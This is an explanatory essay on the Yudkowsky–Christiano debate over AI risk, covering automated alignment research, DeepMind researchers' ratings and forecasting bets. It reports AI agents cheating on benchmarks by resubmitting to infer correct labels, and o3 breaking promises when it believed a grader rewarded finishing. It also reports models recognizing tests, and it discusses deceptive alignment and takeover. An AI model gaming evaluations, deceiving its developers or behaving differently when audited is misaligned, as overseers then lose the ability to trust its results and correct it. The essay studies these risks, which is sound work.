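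The best method also worked on math and coding problems. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question, resubmit, and use the change in score to work out the correct label. But the researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, as you would expect from disagreement 19. Wen and colleagues think, though, that ideas that are harder to check will eventually appear if developers reward only results.

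In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each failure, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark got zero. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

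For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent method won all seven comparisons. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cheated here as well, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the runs for it.

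Anthropic reports that the approach closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the version it released. The figures cover only the ten failures in the study.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that AI is getting good at the research that matters. In a 2026 discussion of Yudkowsky's list, he said that models are still bad at conceptual work and that nobody has much idea how to improve this except by making them better at everything. Someone replied that the published results for automated safety research, including those of Wen and colleagues, are stronger than those for automated capabilities research. The answer was that such projects aren't central examples of what aligning a superintelligence will take.

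The details mostly support Habryka. According to Anthropic, the agents largely converged on methods that researchers already favored, and for one failure, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Chen and colleagues themselves contrast the ten failures in their study with harder problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where there is no good score to improve. Still, in disagreement 7 Christiano claimed only that AI would help meaningfully before it became catastrophically dangerous, and that looks correct.

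### Studying deception before it is dangerous

In those benchmarks, deception means saying something false under pressure. Yudkowsky's point 13 is about a worse kind, in which an AI changes its behavior to fool its developers into thinking it is aligned. He argues that many problems of superintelligence won't naturally appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous, though he allows that people could provoke some of them early.

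Christiano replies in disagreement 16 that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He also argues that it doesn't make the later problems worse, because people die anyway if they fail to solve deception, and can go on to study the rest if they succeed. That's true as long as they still have time.

The 2026 work by Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, is a good example of what Christiano had in mind. They wanted to know whether a model was doing what its developers intended or whatever it predicted its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two behaviors look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

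The researchers trained two copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents, which made opposite claims about the grader's preferences, and compared what the copies did. Putting the claims in documents rather than in the instructions made the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognize a test.

One task forced models to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the job. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version from the same run broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader thus grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

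Christiano can point out that the experiment separates motives that ordinary scores can't, and Yudkowsky can cite its findings. But the method doesn't distinguish a model whose final goal is reward from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal, and the second kind is the one that would wait for a chance to act on its goal.

Some models also recognized the setup as a test. One said it should side with users because graders would reward that. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this behavior occurs, but it is a serious problem for this kind of research. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee it, including by auditing models before release. Such audits are much less useful if the models know they are being audited.

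### Kosoy's objections and Yudkowsky's answer

Most of Christiano's hopes depend on prosaic alignment, which means trying to align AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence. Kosoy is pessimistic about this approach because training can produce a system that pursues a goal of its own and performs well only because it has to. She thinks this becomes more likely the more developers rely on brute force instead of understanding what they build.

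She also doubts Christiano's idea of splitting a big task into small steps that people can check separately. This works for a formal proof, where each line either follows or doesn't. But a complicated informal argument may use concepts you have to learn as you go, and she doesn't think you can learn them from one small piece. An AI could also attack the computer it runs on instead of the person checking its work.

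Training AI to imitate people is inefficient. The training penalizes a wrong spelling just as it does a wrong fact, so the AI uses resources to copy things that don't matter. Kosoy expects an AI designed for the task itself to need far fewer resources. Developers can add reinforcement learning to make an imitator more capable, but then it no longer simply imitates humans, and imitation was supposed to make it safe.

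The underlying problem is that nobody really understands how deep learning generalizes. Kosoy borrows Yudkowsky's argument that if a rocket's designers have overlooked something important, the oversight is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. She wants to stop advancing AI capabilities and work on theory, along with experiments on existing algorithms.

Kosoy had described Yudkowsky as roughly on her side, among those who prefer to solve problems on paper before they show up in real systems. Yudkowsky rejected the description. He doesn't think people can solve alignment by adjusting AIs weak enough to be safe and hoping the results carry over, but he doesn't expect paper solutions to work either. He wants humanity to "back off and augment", meaning to stop and make people more intelligent before continuing.

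This partly answers disagreement 1. Yudkowsky wrote that guessing the solution would be impossibly hard even with some safe, weaker tries first. He thinks such tries don't teach enough for people as intelligent as we are now, not that they teach nothing.

Someone asked how augmented humans would solve the problem. Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He had some guesses, but said that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader found this coy. His answer also leaves a practical difficulty, because augmentation could take decades and he says restraint only buys time.

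## Confidence, predictions and what readers did with the list

Christiano calls Yudkowsky overconfident in five of his 27 disagreements (8, 9, 10, 19 and 22), and he ends *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* by criticizing how Yudkowsky argues. He grants that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations and gives pretty clear arguments for them, but says Yudkowsky then asserts much more than those arguments can support.

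### What Christiano asks for

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky offers little new evidence. He mostly reasons from first principles or draws controversial conclusions from facts nobody disputes, so his case depends entirely on the reasoning. Christiano says nobody has published most of that reasoning in a form critics can examine. Christiano thinks that if Yudkowsky doesn't have the energy to write it up, people who find the position important should.

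In disagreement 8, Christiano says he thinks many of Yudkowsky's claims about how AIs will behave outside their training are roughly right, but too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely to hold when the earlier ones do, the chance that they all hold is about 33%. Yudkowsky can answer that he has several separate arguments for disaster, so one bad step doesn't defeat his whole case.

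In disagreement 23, Christiano says that Yudkowsky tends to identify something that matters in the long run and then assert, without argument, that it will matter soon. One example is the idea that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's code. Christiano expects early AIs to be so messy that they would have to study each other's behavior, much as people do. Kosoy disagrees, arguing that AI systems have many well-documented ingredients and that an AI may understand them better than we do.

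Disagreement 12 is about how science works. Yudkowsky had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012, and had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Kosoy, who usually defends Yudkowsky's side, calls the Higgs prediction "incredibly biased". The AI prediction also looks bad, given the size of the companies leading the field in 2026.

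Yudkowsky also wrote that a world that was going to survive would already have a written plan without gaping holes. Christiano doubts this in disagreement 26. When a reader asked what his own plan was, he said that most worlds, surviving or not, have no such plan. He agreed that the best possible world would have many good plans, and he didn't think ours had one that would hold up under even mildly pessimistic assumptions. Another commenter pointed out that the Wright brothers' plan for flight worked, though it probably wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard.

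Kosoy thinks this misses how reckless the situation is. She compares it to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory nobody understands. It wouldn't reassure you to hear that successful projects often start without a detailed plan.

Christiano suspects that Yudkowsky is relying on intuitions he believes the last 20 years have confirmed. If so, Yudkowsky should be able to predict the future better than people who don't share them. Christiano offers to bet on any questions Yudkowsky chooses, or to supply some himself, and expects Yudkowsky to do slightly worse.

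Alternatively, Yudkowsky may have built up his intuitions by working through arguments. A mathematician can develop a good sense of whether a theorem is true just by proving similar ones. But if two such mathematicians disagree about a theorem, Christiano says, they should settle it by the ordinary rules of proof. The analogy is imperfect because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and alignment researchers have no equivalent. Still, if nobody can wait for a disaster to show who was right, people have to rely mostly on explicit arguments.

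Christiano also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test, which requires stating an opponent's view so well that its holders mistake you for one of them. One reader said Yudkowsky had admitted as much about the most promising approaches to alignment. Christiano might not pass such a test on Yudkowsky's views. He says in disagreement 2 that he can't tell whether there is a realistic picture behind Yudkowsky's stories of doom, and in disagreement 24 that he may have misunderstood point 35.

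### Knowing more than you can explain

A commenter asked why an expert couldn't have correct intuitions that he was unable to explain. Others may reasonably want an explanation before they believe him, but his own confidence should depend on whether he is right, which has little to do with how easily he can persuade them.

The question went to someone who had debated Yudkowsky and largely shared Christiano's impression of him. Yudkowsky had repeatedly told him that his ideas were hard to explain, but he thought that anyone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. He replied that there is no fixed rule for how far to trust unexplained intuitions, but that Yudkowsky did poorly on the criteria he used. He had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions about the future instead of explanations of the past, and Yudkowsky had seemed confused that he cared. He added that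 if Yudkowsky has strong reasons he isn't willing to publish, Yudkowsky should at least say so.

Another participant agreed that intuition can justify high confidence, but thought it usually has to come from successful predictions, including the implicit ones people make whenever they get something to work. For example, a plumber can reasonably be confident that a joint will leak, even if he can't say why, because he has been right about many joints before.

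Yudkowsky's usual defense is that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. That is sometimes true. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But that confidence comes from seeing thousands of grandmasters' games, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligence.

Kosoy has a better defense of Yudkowsky's pessimism. She uses his argument that an oversight is far more likely to blow up a rocket than to improve it. Since human flourishing is a narrow target, she concludes that people should be very worried even without a strong argument that any particular problem will kill them. This seems right if the target really is narrow, but it justifies being very worried, which Christiano already is, rather than nearly certain.

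### The olympiad bet

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems.

Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so it counts in his favor by a factor of at least two. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to have the better model of AI progress would now give Yudkowsky's about a 67% chance. Had the AIs failed, Christiano would have gained much less, because the 92% chance he gave to failure is only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

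A factor of two is weak evidence. It is what you get from seeing a coin land heads once when you are trying to tell whether it is two-headed or fair. The bet was also about how fast AI gets good at mathematics, which is only loosely connected to whether AI will kill everyone. Moving from Christiano's 20% risk to 99.99% would take evidence of about 40,000 to 1, or around fifteen independent results as strong as this one, all favoring disaster.

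### A second look in 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, went back through Yudkowsky's list and concluded that four years of progress had supported Christiano's views more than Yudkowsky's. He was especially impressed that Christiano had predicted training on many short tasks (disagreement 15) when the best model available was GPT-3. He also complained that Yudkowsky's arguments relied heavily on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which made it hard to say what would count against them.

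Daniel Kokotajlo objected to lc's claim that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path "pretty precisely". He said this basically described only Christiano, whose lead wasn't huge and who had made mistakes too, such as the olympiad bet. Someone else replied that he and others had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, and that he would have predicted badly if he had deferred to MIRI's writing. Kokotajlo conceded that Christiano hadn't been alone, but not that the predictions had been precise, and lc toned down the sentence.

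They also found it hard to grade even a concrete claim. In point 8, Yudkowsky says the methods an AI learns for problems we want solved will readily carry over to problems we don't want solved, just as an AI that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. Companies now spend billions on training for particular skills, and lc argued that Yudkowsky had been proved wrong because models improve much faster at those skills than at anything else. He hoped developers could use this to train AIs for safety work.

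Oliver Habryka answered that software engineering is one of the skills companies train hardest, and that people worried about AI improving itself would rather AIs were bad at it. He also said that models trained to be good engineers become good lawyers too. Another participant leaned toward lc's view, and had come to expect slightly slower progress when the training behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 generalized so little. Habryka suggested that differences between models of the same generation depend on which skills their developers train, while each new generation is better at almost everything. If that's right, whether point 8 failed depends on what "readily" means.

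Yudkowsky has made at least one testable prediction, despite the charge that he makes none. When lc said he wished he had a prediction about interpretability to grade, a commenter found one on the forecasting site Manifold. In September 2022 Yudkowsky had asked whether, by the end of 2026, people would be able to look inside a language model and see any useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. The commenter noted that this could mean either that interpretability would make little progress or that the patterns would turn out to be familiar ones.

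### How readers used the numbers

In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader went through the list by number and noted only the points he wouldn't have endorsed outright. In disagreement 22, Christiano had argued that AIs may be less alien than Yudkowsky expects and that, because they are fast and cheap, they could transform the world while still being worse than people at many things. He also claimed that such AIs would make human contributions to alignment obsolete. The reader said that this was a very high bar if taken literally. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong, struck out the phrase and marked it as retracted, but he still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with people's.

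This is the clearest change of mind in the thread. The format helped because the reader could reject a few words without disputing anything else, and Christiano could withdraw them without weakening the rest.

Disagreement 20 led to a more technical exchange. Yudkowsky doubts that you can build a powerful AI by training it to imitate human thought, because so much of that thought never appears in words. Christiano thought there was about a 50-50 chance that imitation would be economically competitive by the time AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky replied that you can certainly train powerful systems this way, but that in the limit you get a system with its own goal, which works out how to imitate people because that serves the goal.

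Christiano distinguished two ways that imitation and goal-seeking can go together. A model might write like a chess player and pick up the ability to plan good moves as a side effect, or it might already be planning toward some goal and write like a chess player because this helps. He said the question was whether models change from the first kind to the second before or after AI becomes superhuman. He thought existing language models were clearly of the first kind, since the easiest way to make them solve a problem was to have them imitate a person solving it. He counted each stronger model of that kind as weak evidence that the change would come late, and asked Yudkowsky for an argument that it would come early.

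The leading models are no longer pure imitators, but the exchange did turn a broad disagreement about imitation into a narrower one about timing.

### The list that stayed private

Another reader had written, but not published, his own list of disagreements when Yudkowsky's post came out. He compared it with Christiano's and found eleven points in common, including doubts about pivotal acts, takeoff and Yudkowsky's claim that nobody else could have written his list. One point missing from Christiano's list was that the first superintelligent AIs probably won't be explicit planners using exotic decision theory, as many of Yudkowsky's arguments seem to assume. The overlap suggests that Christiano's objections weren't just his own, but it is weaker evidence that they were correct, because both men had followed the same debates.

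Yudkowsky asked one reader, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people had been afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did, and urged anyone who thought they had a solution to speak up. The reader answered that he was anxious about posting his thoughts and that Yudkowsky's list had made him so angry that he worried how a reply would sound. He also gave a very minor reason. He was about to teach a course at Harvard on MIRI-style decision theory, had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture, and didn't want Yudkowsky to know him first as the author of an angry list.

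Others blamed Yudkowsky's manner. One said that when a respected leader writes at length about how useless everyone else's work is, people stop proposing things. Yudkowsky found it odd that anyone could feel that way and still write a list of disagreements with him, and suspected such people also feared pushback from others. But one commenter trusted his judgment more because he obviously wasn't trying to impress anyone, and another thought most people kept quiet for the usual reasons people don't publish things.

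Probably all of these played some part. Christiano's post made it easier to disagree with Yudkowsky, and the site's moderators featured the post partly because Yudkowsky's views weren't a consensus and had been getting all the attention.

### Eight researchers at DeepMind

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went further and rated all 43 of Yudkowsky's points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their anonymous ratings, on a scale from agree to disagree, and many of their anonymous comments. Each point came with a one- or two-sentence summary. All eight had read the original list at some point, but some rated only the summaries.

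They agreed most about nine points. These included the claims that human level is nothing special for AI, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on a goal doesn't make it pursue that goal. They disagreed most with Yudkowsky on four:

- that somebody must carry out a pivotal act (6)
- that people confuse two different approaches to alignment, one where the AI accepts correction and one where it acts on its own judgment (24)
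- that nobody can train others to notice lethal problems (39)
- that a surviving world would have a plan by now (42)

The first and last of these are also in Christiano's list. The team was split on another sixteen points, from which the post draws seven cruxes, such as whether capabilities will increase smoothly and whether AIs will be useful for alignment before they are good at deception.

Some respondents used Christiano's numbering as shorthand. Two mostly agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but called the point misleading and referred to his disagreement 1. Another cited disagreement 24 on whether AIs can check each other.

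The survey had a serious flaw, which the post admits. People often agreed with a statement but not with what it was supposed to imply. For example, Yudkowsky says in point 26 that discovering an AI is planning to kill us wouldn't tell us how to build one that isn't. One researcher mostly agreed, but added that such a discovery would massively change the debate about risk. A single rating can't express both opinions. The person who ran the survey later said it would be better to rate the statement and its implications separately, and was sorry that no other group had repeated the survey.

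At least one person outside alignment research did something similar alone. *Thoughts on List of Lethalities*, also from August 2022, records their quick reactions to each point before they adjusted them toward what the field seemed to think. The main aim was to encourage others to try it.

### Misreadings and missing priorities

Because Christiano often doesn't restate the claim he is answering, readers can easily miss when he has misunderstood it. In disagreement 15 he says that Yudkowsky's point 11 ignores the kind of AI people are likely to build. The reader who prompted the retraction understood point 11 differently, though he wasn't sure. He took Yudkowsky to be posing a dilemma: an AI trained on safe, easy tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology, or becomes generally intelligent and kills you when you ask it to build nanotechnology. If that reading is right, describing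 a more realistic training method doesn't answer Yudkowsky unless you also say which half of the dilemma it avoids.

Point 13 is a clearer case of misreading. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, but he overlooks Yudkowsky's remark that people could provoke some problems early. lc thought Christiano hadn't read that part. The misreading doesn't affect Christiano's other objection, that the problems deception hides hardly change the overall chance of solving alignment.

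The list also gives little idea of which disagreements matter most. Christiano says in disagreement 21 that most of his points aren't part of his central hopes for alignment, so you could refute many of them without changing his mind. Readers had to find the cruxes themselves. One reader picked disagreement 7, on how useful AI becomes before it is catastrophically dangerous, because that disagreement would explain many of the others. Kosoy sorted the disagreements into three groups: takeoff, prosaic alignment and how people should argue.

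A later comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* defends the format. The commenter thought that most people working on the problem were closer to Christiano where he and Yudkowsky disagree, and that the post had made this visible. He still sent it to people who had followed the debate on social media and thought there was one "safety" camp arguing with the optimists. He thought that just stating your beliefs can be useful for that purpose "even without much justification".
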